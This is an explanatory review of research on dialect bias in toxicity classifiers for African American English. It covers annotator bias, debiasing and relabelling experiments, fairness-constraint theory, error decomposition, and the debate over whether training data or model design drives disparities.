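Sap and colleagues tested whether annotators judge AAE differently when they have more context. They sampled 1,351 tweets across dialects and toxicity labels from the Davidson and Founta datasets, and collected five annotations of each tweet in each of three conditions, with different workers in each. One group saw only the tweet. A second also saw its estimated dialect, with instructions to treat this as a sign of the author's race. A third was asked to consider the author's likely race, based on the dialect. Here are the shares of "yes" answers for AAE tweets:

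| Question | Tweet only | Dialect shown | Race considered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could this offend anyone? | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| Does this offend you? | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |

Workers could also answer "maybe", which Sap and colleagues counted as half a "yes". On that scale, the average score for being offensive to anyone fell from 0.55 to 0.44 in both conditions. The average score for being offensive to the worker fell from 0.33 to 0.25 when workers considered race, but showing the dialect had no significant effect.

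The experiment shows that what annotators know affects their labels, but it doesn't show which labels are right. About 75% of the annotators were white, and some may have answered more leniently to avoid seeming prejudiced. Garg and colleagues warn that information about a speaker can also have the opposite effect, by triggering an annotator's biases.

Labels can also depend on annotators' beliefs. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes later work by Sap and others (2022), in which annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. Such annotators would label some harmless AAE as toxic and some toxic anti-Black language as harmless.

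### Debiasing compared with relabelling

Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, compared corrected labels with several ways of working around the original ones. They fine-tuned a large version of RoBERTa on the Founta data, leaving out spam and merging "abusive" and "hateful" into "toxic". They tried three automatic methods:

- Learned-Mixin trains two models together. One sees only the dialect scores and is meant to absorb the link between dialect and toxicity, so that the other relies on different evidence. The researchers then discard the first model.
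- AFLite deletes tweets that simple classifiers predict easily, since shallow clues may be giving away their labels.
- DataMaps tracks how confident a model is in each tweet's label during training, and sorts the tweets into easy, ambiguous and hard. The researchers trained a separate classifier on each kind.

AFLite and DataMaps kept a third of the training tweets, with the original ratio of toxic to harmless. Zhou and colleagues also ran each classifier on 12,000 tweets by authors who had stated their race. All figures are percentages, except the gap, which is in percentage points:

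| Training method | False positive rate, AAE | Flagged, African American authors | Flagged, white authors | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 16.8 | 12.6 | 7.2 | 5.4 |
| Learned-Mixin | 16.1 | 12.6 | 7.5 | 5.1 |
| Random third | 16.7 | 13.2 | 8.3 | 5.0 |
| AFLite | 16.8 | 11.6 | 7.3 | 4.3 |
| DataMaps, ambiguous | 16.0 | 12.2 | 6.8 | 5.4 |
| DataMaps, hard | 13.7 | 11.7 | 6.4 | 5.3 |
| DataMaps, easy | 19.5 | 16.3 | 8.5 | 7.8 |
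| Relabelled AAE | 12.7 | 10.6 | 6.9 | 3.7 |

Deleting two-thirds of the tweets at random hardly changed the false positive rate. Training on the hard tweets lowered it by three points but barely narrowed the racial gap. AFLite narrowed the gap by about a point but did not improve the false positive rate.

For the last row, Zhou and colleagues assumed that an AAE tweet should have the same label as its WAE equivalent. They gave GPT-3, a language model from 2020, four example translations and had it rewrite AAE tweets in WAE. If a tweet was labelled toxic but a classifier judged its translation harmless, they changed the tweet's label to harmless. They relabelled 954 of the 8,260 toxic AAE tweets this way, which gave the lowest false positive rate and the smallest gap.

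The relabelled data produced a fairer classifier than the hard tweets, even though it still had a stronger correlation between AAE and toxicity (0.35 versus 0.29). A weaker correlation between dialect and toxicity is therefore not a reliable sign of better labels.

Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changed labels and agreed with 84% on average, which suggests that around 150 of the 954 changes were wrong. Relabelling could only turn toxic labels into harmless ones, so some of the drop in flagging may simply come from having fewer toxic AAE examples. The racial comparison is fairly small, since only 374 of the 4,132 authors in the full collection were African American. If they tweeted about as much as the others, the two-point fall in flagging amounts to about 20 tweets. Zhou and colleagues warn against using this relabelling method in practice, partly because GPT-3 had probably seen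 little AAE in training. They recommend translations written by people and labels from AAE speakers or experts.

### When the test labels have the same bias

Zhou and colleagues also caution that their performance scores are not fully reliable, because the test labels came from the same annotators as the training labels. To see how much this can matter, take the 1,000 AAE tweets in the invented dataset as a test set. The old classifier has learned the annotators' mistakes, and the new one has largely unlearned them:

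| Result on 1,000 AAE tweets | Old classifier | New classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless, labelled harmless: flagged | 60 of 600 | 60 of 600 |
| Harmless, labelled abusive: flagged | 160 of 200 | 40 of 200 |
| Abusive, labelled abusive: flagged | 180 of 200 | 180 of 200 |
| Measured false positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| True false positive rate | 27.5% | 12.5% |
| Measured accuracy | 88% | 76% |
| True accuracy | 76% | 88% |

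The new classifier is much fairer and more accurate, but the measured false positive rate doesn't change and the measured accuracy falls by 12 points. A developer who trusted the labels would therefore choose the old classifier.

Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, derived limits on how far such measurements can be off. They studied tools that predict reoffending, where the data records arrests rather than crimes. Swapping the labels in their formula adapts it to moderation. Let F be the share of all AAE tweets that are labelled harmless but flagged, T the share that are labelled harmless and let through, and α the share that are harmless but labelled abusive. If annotators never label an abusive tweet harmless, then

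F / (F + T + α) ≤ true false positive rate ≤ (F + α) / (F + T + α)

The lower limit applies if the classifier flags none of the mislabelled tweets, and the upper limit applies if it flags them all. The measured rate, F / (F + T), is too low whenever the classifier flags mislabelled tweets more often than other harmless ones, which is likely if it was trained on the same annotators' labels.

In the Founta counts used earlier, only 13.2% of AAE tweets are labelled neutral. Suppose another 10% of AAE tweets are harmless but mislabelled, and a classifier has a measured false positive rate of 20%. Its true rate could be anywhere from 11% to 54%, depending on how many of the mislabelled tweets it flags. If an abusive tweet is instead labelled harmless, correctly flagging it counts as a false positive.

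Fogliato and colleagues reanalysed COMPAS, a tool used in US courts, assuming that white defendants reoffended as often as black defendants did in the arrest data. For most of the ways COMPAS might have scored the white defendants whose reoffending went unrecorded, the racial disparities were larger than those measured from the arrest data.

Researchers have several ways to avoid relying on the annotators' labels, each with its own assumption. Sap, Zhou and Xia reported how often classifiers flag unlabelled tweets, but those rates depend on how much real abuse the tweets contain. Other researchers compare two versions of the same text in different dialects, which works only if the meaning stays the same, or collect new labels from AAE speakers.

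### When a fairness constraint can recover the right classifier

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, proved that a classifier can sometimes overcome biased labels without anyone correcting them. They had decisions such as loans in mind, so their favourable label corresponds to "harmless" here. They make these assumptions:

- The best possible classifier lets through the same share of tweets in each dialect. The true label differs from its answer with probability η, at random and equally often in both dialects.
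- Some AAE tweets may be missing from the training data. A harmless one survives with probability h and an abusive one with probability a.
- Annotators then mislabel a share ν of the remaining harmless AAE tweets as abusive, at random.
- There is unlimited training data, and the classifier can use a different rule for each dialect.

Training then looks for the classifier that makes the fewest errors on the biased labels while satisfying equal opportunity on those same labels. If r is the share of AAE tweets before any go missing, this finds the best classifier for the true labels as long as both of these conditions hold:

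(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)(1 − 2ν)h − ηa] > 0

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)a − η(1 − 2ν)h] > 0

Because the mislabelling is random, the tweets still labelled harmless are a random sample of the harmless ones. The best classifier therefore lets through the same share of them in both dialects, which satisfies the constraint. Under that constraint, a classifier that flagged every AAE tweet would also have to flag every WAE tweet, which would cause many errors if the WAE group is large.

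Equalising the groups can remove this protection. Suppose annotators mislabel 80% of the harmless AAE tweets, η is 0.2 and no tweets are missing. Without the constraint, the classifier would flag all AAE tweets. If AAE makes up 10% of the data, the left side of the first condition is 0.47, and the constraint recovers the best classifier. If a researcher deletes WAE tweets until the groups are equal, the left side falls to −0.04, and the constrained classifier with the fewest errors flags every tweet in both dialects.

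Blum and Stangl also considered reweighting AAE to give it the same label mix as WAE. This recovers the best classifier if the data has only one of the two faults, missing harmless tweets or mislabelled ones, so equalising the label mixes can help even though it corrects no labels. But the faults can also offset each other in the label mix. For example, 400 AAE tweets might include 100 harmless and 300 abusive ones. If 200 of the abusive tweets are missing and annotators mislabel half of the harmless ones, 50 of the remaining 200 are labelled harmless. This 25% matches the true share, so reweighting changes nothing. With slightly more mislabelling, an unconstrained classifier would flag every AAE tweet.

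Equalized odds fails when annotators mislabel one group more than the other. *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* (2022) uses a simulation to explain why. If 40% of the labels in one group are wrong, even the best classifier matches only 60% of that group's labels. It matches a larger share in a group with fewer wrong labels, so it appears to violate equalized odds.

In *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, Sharma and Deshpande (2023) showed that the theorem's two conditions are necessary as well as sufficient. They also derived similar conditions for demographic parity, for which Blum and Stangl had given only an example of failure. The equal opportunity result still holds if η varies from tweet to tweet below a fixed limit. It also holds for any data distribution if the classifier may decline to judge uncertain cases, provided the best such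 classifier is fair on the cases it does judge. But if the same bias keeps affecting the data, recovery can eventually become impossible. Sharma and Deshpande acknowledge that such simple models don't accurately represent real-world bias.

For dialect, the weakest assumption is that mislabelling is random. If the old classifier in the invented test set also flags 10% of harmless WAE tweets, it satisfies equal opportunity on the annotators' labels, even though it actually flags 27.5% of harmless AAE tweets. Its mistakes are concentrated on the harmless tweets that annotators mislabelled, which the constraint excludes because it compares only tweets labelled harmless.

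Experiments on data other than text also suggest that wrong labels can do more harm than too few examples from a group. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) used five datasets of personal or community records and two of medical images. They removed members of a disadvantaged group from the training data or changed some of their favourable labels to unfavourable ones, then tested the models on unaltered data. Under-representation caused less discrimination than researchers commonly assume. Label bias was more serious, especially when other features revealed group membership, as the wording of a tweet can reveal dialect.

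### Labels from AAE speakers

Recent studies have asked members of the affected groups for labels. In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, three African American AAE speakers and nine people who did not speak AAE labelled the emotions in 875 tweets. The researchers used only the AAE speakers' labels as the reference for tweets with many AAE features. By that standard, SpanEmo, a popular emotion model, wrongly detected anger in 60% of the AAE-heavy tweets without anger, compared with 25% of the other tweets without anger. The leading models' output usually matched the labels of people who did not speak AAE more closely than those of AAE speakers.

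Those people reported more disgust in AAE than the AAE speakers did, but less of every other emotion, including anger. The reference labels also rest on few judgements, since one person labelled about a quarter of the AAE-heavy tweets and two people labelled the rest.

*ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) collected about 40,000 toxicity labels for 6,822 posts about eight groups. Half came from members of the group each post was about. Members and non-members disagreed on 27.5% of the posts, and non-members called posts toxic more often overall, including posts about Black people. Existing moderation systems matched the members' labels 63.6% of the time on average. Always answering "harmless" would have done almost as well, because only 40% of the posts were toxic. The posts about Black people are not necessarily written in AAE, so these results do not directly measure dialect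 bias.

Members of the same group also disagree with each other. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked six Black annotators whether they would report posts containing the n-word. Their agreement across the questions was 0.06, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The sample was small and came from a network of AI researchers, but interviews also pointed to real differences in experience. The annotators sometimes gave different answers depending on whether they imagined the author as Black. A dataset that stores only the text and a majority label loses both the disagreement and the annotators' assumptions about the author's race.

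### Labels from language models

Language models could relabel a large dataset much more cheaply, but they may repeat the bias. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, gave 19 models 20 pairs of messages, each with the same content in AAE and in standard English. Eighteen models labeled the AAE versions toxic more often, and the average difference across all 19 was 9.1 percentage points. All 19 labeled the AAE versions angry more often, by an average of 15.3 points. The models included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, both since superseded. Törnberg added the AAE features systematically, so the texts may not sound like what AAE speakers would write.

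Törnberg warns that the usual check of comparing a model's labels with a small set of human labels is unlikely to reveal this bias. A random sample of 200 Founta tweets would include about 18 in AAE, and a 9-point difference would change fewer than two of their labels.

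## Is the training data or the model design to blame?

Usually both are to blame. The mix of examples in the training data can create a disparity between groups, but researchers have also made disparities larger or smaller by changing only the model or how they trained it. The two interact, so the same change to the data can help one model and harm another. To look for the cause of a particular disparity, a developer can separately try adding examples from the worse-served group, using a different model, and giving the model more information about each text.

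### Bias, variance and noise

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, worked out what each of these changes should do. Imagine training the same kind of classifier on many random samples of tweets, all of the same size. For any tweet, the main prediction is the answer that most of these classifiers give. The optimal prediction is the answer most likely to be right, given everything the classifier can see. The error then has three parts:

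- Noise is how often the optimal prediction is wrong, for instance because the same words can be a joke or a threat.
- Bias is the error that arises when the main prediction differs from the optimal one.
- Variance is how often individual classifiers disagree with the main prediction.

"Bias" here means systematic error, not unfair treatment. Averaged over the tweets in dialect z, the parts add up to the expected error:

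Error(z) = N(z) + B(z) + V(z)

The disparity is the difference between the two sums:

Gap = |[N(AAE) − N(WAE)] + [B(AAE) − B(WAE)] + [V(AAE) − V(WAE)]|

In yes-or-no decisions, some parts of the error can be negative. Suppose 70 of 100 classifiers flag a tweet, although tweets with that wording are harmless 90% of the time. The majority is wrong about most of these tweets, so bias is 1. The 30 dissenting classifiers lower the error, so variance contributes −0.30. Noise contributes −0.04, because the majority is right about the few abusive tweets. The total is 0.66, which matches the direct calculation, 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1.

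Each part responds to a different remedy:

| Main source of the gap | More AAE tweets | A more flexible model | More information about each tweet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | Narrows the gap | May widen it | Little effect |
| Bias | Can shift errors from AAE to WAE | Narrows the gap | May narrow it |
| Noise | No effect | No effect | Narrows the gap |

If the noise differs between groups, no model can be expected to close the gap unless it gets more information or makes avoidable errors. Chen and colleagues argue that most fairness methods make avoidable errors, adding bias or variance in one group to offset the difference in noise. They think this is justified only if the model is already close to the best possible and nobody can measure anything more.

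Variance is the easiest part of the error to estimate, because a developer can retrain the model on resampled data and measure how much its predictions change. Bias and noise are hard to separate in text because it has so many features. But noise doesn't depend on the model, so it cancels out when a developer compares two models' error gaps between groups on the same data.

### An invented learning curve

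A learning curve plots a classifier's error against the number of training examples. Chen and colleagues found that the error rates for each group followed a curve of the form

Error = α / n^β + δ

where n is the number of examples from the group. The first term shrinks as n grows. The floor, δ, is the bias and noise that would remain with unlimited data.

Suppose the false positive rate is 12% + 300/√n percentage points for AAE and 5% + 300/√n for WAE. A developer starts with 2,500 AAE tweets and 40,000 WAE tweets. These invented figures show what several changes would do:

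| Training set or change | AAE | WAE | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 AAE and 40,000 WAE tweets | 18.0% | 6.5% | 11.5 |
| Delete WAE tweets until 2,500 remain | 18.0% | 11.0% | 7.0 |
| Instead, collect AAE tweets up to 10,000 | 15.0% | 6.5% | 8.5 |
| Collect AAE tweets up to 40,000 | 13.5% | 6.5% | 7.0 |
| Then use a more flexible model | 9.5% | 6.5% | 3.0 |
| Then show it the conversation as well | 7.5% | 5.5% | 2.0 |

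When the groups are the same size, the gap is 7 points, whether the developer deletes WAE tweets or collects more AAE tweets. Deletion reaches that gap only by making the classifier worse on WAE. The 7 points are the difference between the two groups' floors, so collecting more tweets would not remove them. Using the more flexible model removes four points, which must have been bias, and adding the conversation removes one more, which was noise. The remaining two points could be bias or noise.

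In the experiment by Zhou, Sap and colleagues described in the previous section, training on a random third of the tweets gave almost the same false positive rate for AAE as training on all of them. The rate seems to have levelled off as the amount of training data increased, so more tweets of the same kind, labelled by the same annotators, would probably not have helped much. However, the whole dataset has only a few hundred harmless AAE tweets, so a small improvement could have gone unnoticed.

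### Label skew and wrong labels

When the decomposition is applied to false positive rates, a disparity that comes from a difference in label mix can count as noise. Suppose a word appears in 100 AAE tweets, of which 80 are abusive, and 100 WAE tweets, of which 20 are abusive. If a classifier can recognise the dialect but has no other useful clue, it is most accurate when it flags all the AAE tweets and none of the WAE ones. It then misclassifies 20% of each group, but its false positive rate is 100% for AAE and 0% for WAE, and that whole gap counts as noise.

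Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that equal performance across groups is an unreliable measure of fairness when the data accurately reflects real differences between the groups. If researchers selected the data in a way that made it unrepresentative, comparing performance by group may be invalid unless the researchers state their assumptions about the selection. Searching for abusive tweets by keyword is this kind of selection.

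Chen and colleagues also leave biased labels out of their analysis. If annotators usually mark a friendly AAE phrase as abusive, a classifier that learns this mistake makes the optimal prediction and has no measured bias.

### The decomposition on real data

Chen and colleagues tested their approach on the Adult income data. When they increased the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 records, the gap between men and women in false negative rates fell by 40%. They estimated it would fall to about 4 points with unlimited data. But the gap in false positive rates was about 8 points on the full dataset, and they estimated it would stay there with unlimited data.

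One of their methods estimated the noise at 10% to 19% for men and 4% to 7% for women, which suggests that noise explains much of the difference in overall error. Another method gave overlapping ranges for men and women. They also looked for the groups that accounted for the gap. Among managers and executives who earned over $50,000, the model missed 41.2% of the women and 15.7% of the men. In other occupations, the figures were 54.3% and 46.1%. The available features may predict managers' pay better for men than for women, in which case more detailed job categories could help.

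A second test used notes on 25,879 intensive care patients to predict which of them would die. White patients made up 71% of the data, but the model had the lowest error for Hispanic patients, who made up 3.4%, so scarcity did not determine which group had the most accurate predictions. Error rates also differed greatly between Hispanic and Black patients, although their death rates were similar (10.3% and 10.9%). More data narrowed some of the gaps between groups.

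The third test gave the strongest support for collecting more data. The task was to predict ratings from book reviews, and the squared error was 0.358 for books by women and 0.224 for books by men. Chen and colleagues estimated that sampling more reviews for the less represented gender could eliminate the difference.

### Evidence that the mix of groups matters

The learning curve above assumes that a group's error depends only on its own examples. *Representation Matters* adds a term for the size of the whole training set:

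Error(g) ≈ σ² / n_g^p + τ² / n^q + δ

Here n_g is the number of examples from group g and n is the total. The other symbols are constants fitted to the data, and they can differ between groups. For a dialect classifier, the first term would cover what it can learn only from AAE tweets, such as the friendly uses of a word. The second would cover what it can learn from any tweet, such as how people phrase threats. If the second term is large, deleting WAE tweets makes the classifier worse on AAE too.

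The fits varied widely across five datasets. For pictures of animals and vehicles, images from one group contributed almost nothing to results on the other. For book reviews in two genres, the total number of reviews mattered more than the number in each genre. For skin images, those of older patients helped with younger patients, but not the reverse. Many different constants fit the same data about equally well, so the fitted values are only a rough guide.

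In the same experiments, changing a group's share of a fixed-size training set could change that group's error considerably while hardly affecting the average error. Reweighting helped most when one group was nearly absent, but it helped less than starting with a good mix of groups. On the book reviews, reweighting increased the error.

A pilot sample could also guide data collection. The researchers fitted the curves to 2,500 reviews from each genre, then used the curves to choose the mix of genres for a larger sample. This mix gave a lower error on the worse-served genre than either equal numbers or the natural proportions, without raising the average error. Results varied between trials, however.

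Stronger evidence comes from chest X-rays. In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) trained networks to recognise 14 diseases and varied the share of women in the training images. They kept the total at 48,568 images and gave men and women the same number of cases of each disease, so label skew could not explain the results. They repeated the experiment with 20 random splits, and gender imbalance also produced biased classifiers with two other network designs and a second dataset.

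Networks trained only on men did worse on women, and vice versa. Even when a gender made up 25% of the training images, average performance on it was significantly lower than with a balanced set. But replacing half of the images in an all-women training set with images of men did not measurably reduce performance on women.

On a different X-ray dataset, Alloula and colleagues found that raising a gender's share of the training data from 0% to 100% improved accuracy on that gender by only about 0.4 points. They used networks pretrained on X-rays of both men and women, and trained them to detect only one condition. Larrazabal and colleagues used networks pretrained only on ordinary photographs.

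Reducing a group's share of the training data can also worsen a model's performance on that group while narrowing the gap between groups. In *WIDER-FAIR* (2026), a study of face detection, removing women's faces from the training data made the model worse at finding women but narrowed the gap between the sexes, while removing men's faces widened it. This would make sense if the original model was better at finding women.

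The best evidence that new data can help with dialect is still the Jamaican Patois work described earlier, in which a speech recognition model improved greatly after training on new recordings. In language identification, researchers have documented the disparity but have not shown that more AAE data removes it. *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing* (Blodgett, 2017) extended an earlier test from 200 tweets to 20,000 and again found that tools wrongly classified AAE tweets as non-English more often. Short tweets add noise because they give any tool less text to classify, but the disparity persisted among tweets of similar length.

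### When balanced images still leave a disparity

Wang and colleagues tested whether balancing the numbers of men and women within every label stops a model from exaggerating the link between gender and label. They used the COCO photographs and imSitu, a collection of pictures labelled with activities such as cooking. They trained one network to guess a person's gender from the correct labels and another to guess it from the image model's output, and they called the accuracy of these guesses leakage.

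Random mistakes make a model's predictions less informative about gender than the correct labels. Wang and colleagues therefore corrupted the correct labels at random until they were only as accurate as the model, then measured leakage again. Amplification is the model's leakage minus the leakage from these corrupted labels. Guessing gender at random would give a leakage of 50%.

| Training images | Leakage, correct labels | Leakage, model output | Leakage, corrupted labels | Amplification |
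|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, original | 67.7% | 70.5% | 60.5% | 9.9 |
| COCO, balanced | 53.2% | 63.2% | 52.9% | 10.4 |
| imSitu, original | 68.3% | 76.9% | 56.5% | 20.5 |
| imSitu, balanced | 54.0% | 74.8% | 53.2% | 21.6 |

Balancing almost eliminated leakage from the labels but didn't reduce amplification. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models rely on unlabelled things in the pictures. For example, if the training set has equal numbers of men and women cooking, but children often appear in the cooking pictures, a model may learn to associate children with cooking. If children appear more often with women, the model will then predict cooking too often for women.

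In tweets, the equivalent might be a topic or slang term that is more common in one dialect and appears in many abusive tweets. Balancing dialect within each label leaves that connection in place. The connection is still a fault in the data, so the experiment is better evidence against simple balancing than against the data being a cause.

The measure may exaggerate the problem. The network that predicted gender from the model's output received detailed scores, while the one that used the labels received only a yes or no for each label. Scores can reveal gender even if they never lead to a wrong decision. Leakage from the models' output did fall with balancing, especially on COCO. The experiment doesn't show whether the models made more errors about women.

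An adversary worked better than balancing. On COCO, it cut amplification from 9.9 to 4.6 points and lowered the F-score only from 53.8 to 52.5. Using an adversary on the balanced images cut amplification further, to 2.5 points, but the F-score fell to 39.0, mostly because balancing had discarded nearly three-quarters of the images.

### Different models on the same data

Dooley, Dickerson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Bias Mitigation*, varied the model instead. In 355 runs, they trained 29 face recognition network designs on gender-balanced subsets of two datasets, with different loss functions, optimisers and learning rates. For each photograph, they counted how many images of other people the network placed closer to it than another image of the same person. They compared the average counts for men and women, a measure they call rank disparity.

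The disparity varied greatly between designs and was only weakly related to accuracy. Among the reasonably accurate models, the correlation between error and disparity was 0.11 on one dataset and 0.29 on the other. An automated search then found new designs with both low error and low disparity. On CelebA, these clearly outperformed existing designs of similar accuracy. On the larger VGGFace2 dataset, the improvement was modest. The new design had a disparity of 0.23, compared with 0.27 for the best existing design, but the existing design had a slightly lower error.

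Dooley and colleagues conclude that bias is inherent in network designs. They cite earlier work in which untrained face recognition networks with random weights showed the same disparities as trained ones. Training data cannot have caused a disparity in an untrained network, but the test photographs could have. If the women's photographs resemble each other more than the men's do, they will be harder for any network to tell apart. Equal numbers of men and women also don't guarantee equally varied or clear photographs, and the gender mix was the same in all 355 runs.

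Dooley and colleagues also tested data and design together by corrupting some training labels for the gender that a model served better, an established way to reduce disparity. They tried this on eight combinations of design and dataset. Disparity fell in three and rose in five, and error increased in all eight. On the same dataset, disparity fell from 2.18 to 0.03 for one of the new designs and rose from 1.96 to 4.50 for another.

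How a model is trained can matter as much as its design. *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019) describes a test on 60,000 WAE tweets and 1,000 AAE tweets, with happy and sad tweets equally common in each dialect. Differentially private training limits the influence of any single example and adds random noise, so that the model reveals little about the people in the data. With this method, accuracy on WAE remained almost perfect, but accuracy on AAE was much lower than with ordinary training. However, the task was artificial, because the researchers had added an emoji to 90% of the tweets to speed up training, using a different one for each combination of dialect and sentiment. The result may mainly reflect how hard it is to learn a rare emoji under private training.

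Retraining can change a disparity even if the design stays the same. In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025), models trained on different small samples of the same data often had similar accuracy but flagged groups at very different rates. A single training run is therefore weak evidence that a new dataset or design has reduced a disparity.

More flexible models can also help, as the bias term implies. *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) compares generators, which are programs that learn the patterns in real records and produce artificial ones. Classifiers trained on the artificial records usually lost more accuracy for Black people than for white people. More flexible generators preserved accuracy better for every group and usually reduced the disparity. Fitting a separate model to each group helped the best generator but increased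 the disparity for most of the others. Similarly, when Chen and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each group, errors rose in both groups because each classifier had less data.

Alloula and colleagues changed both the data and the training method. In their experiments on online comments, described earlier, a group's share of the training data mattered much more when they retrained the whole network than when they retrained only the last layer. The comments were an exception to their general finding that common explanations fail to predict which groups will benefit from a larger share. The groups that gained most were those on which the model had initially performed worst and those with an uneven label mix.

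### The dispute over data and design

People who blame the data often use the slogan "bias in, bias out". Shahbazi and colleagues use it in their survey and write that nobody can expect fair outcomes without addressing problems such as representation bias. The best-known reply, Hooker's *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"* (2021), argues that design choices can also cause or worsen disparities. Its examples include training time and the use of differential privacy, both of which can affect accuracy on under-represented groups.

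Hooker also doubts that developers can fix the data well enough. According to *Bias in the Machine?* (2026), she argues that they would need to know in advance which attributes will lead to harm, and have complete and reliable labels for them. Even then, a model may use other features as substitutes for those attributes. Hate speech datasets meet the second condition poorly because researchers have to infer dialect from the text. A model can also use topics or slang as substitutes for dialect.

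The two positions are compatible, since Shahbazi and colleagues say fixing the data is necessary and Hooker says it isn't enough. The practical disagreement is about whether to change the data or the model design first, and the answer may depend on what a researcher compares.

*Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) compared the influence of training data with that of the people who build models. About 400 machine learning engineers were asked to predict people's mathematics scores from biographical details, and were randomly assigned to four groups. One group received training data with realistic gaps in who was included, and another received a representative sample. The other two received the flawed data with a reminder about algorithmic bias, and one of these also received a short technical guide to correcting it.

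In an experiment by Cowgill and colleagues, flawed training data caused most of the bias in the predictions. About a third of the benefit of better data came from engineers working harder when they had it. Reminders improved accuracy, mainly by reducing variance. The technical guide reduced bias for engineers who understood it, but most did not follow it. The study found no evidence that women, minority engineers or people with low scores on a test of implicit bias wrote less biased programs. The results are strong evidence that data matters, at least for this task. But the experiment randomised the data and the advice, not the type of model, so it doesn't show how much design contributes.

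Dividing the blame between the data and the model design may not be possible. Suppose a gap is 15 points when AAE is scarce and training is private. Adding AAE tweets cuts it to 3, switching to ordinary training cuts it to 4, and doing both cuts it to 2. Scarce data then seems to account for 12 points and private training for 11, although fixing both removes only 13. Either change would remove most of the gap, so the easier one may be the better choice.

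Iftimie and Zinn's hate speech experiment may show a similar interaction. Matching the label mixes widened the gap in wrong "abusive" labels for the plain classifier but narrowed it for the classifier with gradient reversal, although differences that small could be due to chance. *Position* (2026) argues that no theory yet predicts how a change in training data will change a model's behaviour, and that fairness work therefore still proceeds by trial and error. For now, to find out whether balancing will help a particular classifier, a developer has to train it several times with balancing and several times without.

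## Does balancing still help when the model is pretrained?

Balancing can still help a pretrained model, but the results vary with what the model has already learned. In image experiments, small changes to the fine-tuning data offset much of the bias from pretraining, while a similar change did little in an experiment on text. In the one experiment that balanced dialects directly, the benefit was large, but only compared with training data that contained almost no dialect text. Many platforms now use moderation models they don't train, so they have no training data to balance.

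Developers now rarely train a text classifier from scratch. They start with a language model that another organisation has pretrained on a vast amount of text, usually by having it predict missing or upcoming words, and fine-tune it on a much smaller set of labelled examples. They can choose the labelled examples but cannot change the mix of dialects in the pretraining text. Iftimie and Zinn, for example, fine-tuned the pretrained model RoBERTa on their balanced tweets.

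Some platforms skip the fine-tuning too. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) describes a shift from older services such as Perspective to language models that apply a moderation policy written in ordinary English to each post. Some are general-purpose models, and others are guard models, which a company has already fine-tuned to recognise harmful text. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark, lists 10,500 training samples for ShieldGemma and 86,759 for WildGuard. For Llama Guard 4 it lists only "In-house Data", so a platform that uses this model cannot check the balance of dialects in its training data.

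### Pretraining compared with fine-tuning data

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, tried to separate the effects of the two stages. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on two tasks. The first was predicting people's occupations from online biographies with the pronouns removed, and they compared how often the model was right about people originally described as "she" and as "he". The second was detecting toxic comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages, and they measured false positives for comments mentioning any of 50 identity terms, such as "gay" or "Muslim".

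The researchers altered the pretrained model before fine-tuning it. They replaced its weights with random ones, which undoes the pretraining, added noise to its word representations, or applied a debiasing method to those representations. None of these changes affected the disparities between occupations much. The disparities of the model with random weights had a correlation of 0.93 with those of the ordinary model, and with debiasing at 50 times the standard strength, the correlation was 0.96.

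The fine-tuning data predicted the disparities better than the pretrained model's bias did. When "she" biographies were 10% more common in an occupation, the ratio of women's to men's recognition rates was 6.5% higher. A large reduction in the pretrained model's bias was associated with a change of only 0.5% in that ratio. On the Wikipedia comments, a 10% increase in toxic mentions of a term was associated with a 6.3% higher false positive rate, compared with 3.7% for a large increase in the model's negative associations with the term.

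Steed and colleagues balanced the fine-tuning data by undersampling the more common pronoun in each occupation. The disparities hardly changed, though you would expect balancing to reduce them, and the correlation between the disparities before and after was 0.94. The researchers point out that resampling changes how often a pronoun and an occupation occur together, but not the sentences in which they occur.

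This seems to conflict with the earlier result of Han and colleagues, in which balancing within each occupation narrowed the gap on such biographies by more than a third. The measure may explain part of the difference, because a correlation ignores the overall size of the disparities. If balancing had halved the disparity in every occupation, the correlation would still be 1. However, Steed and colleagues also describe the disparities themselves as fairly stable.

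A further test on the Wikipedia comments helps to explain why changing one stage may not be enough. Steed and colleagues removed every comment that mentioned an identity term from the fine-tuning data, then fine-tuned models with and without pretraining. The table shows how closely each model's disparities matched those of the ordinary model, as a correlation:

| Comments with identity terms | Pretrained | Not pretrained |
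|---|---|---|
| Kept | 1 (the ordinary model) | 0.64 |
| Removed | 0.93 | 0.09 |

Either source alone could produce much of the pattern, which disappeared only when both were missing. The pretrained model classified the single word "gay" as toxic, probably because it had learned from the web that people often use it as an insult. However, the models without pretraining are a weak comparison, because the one trained on all the comments was only 67.4% accurate, compared with 94.3% for the ordinary model.

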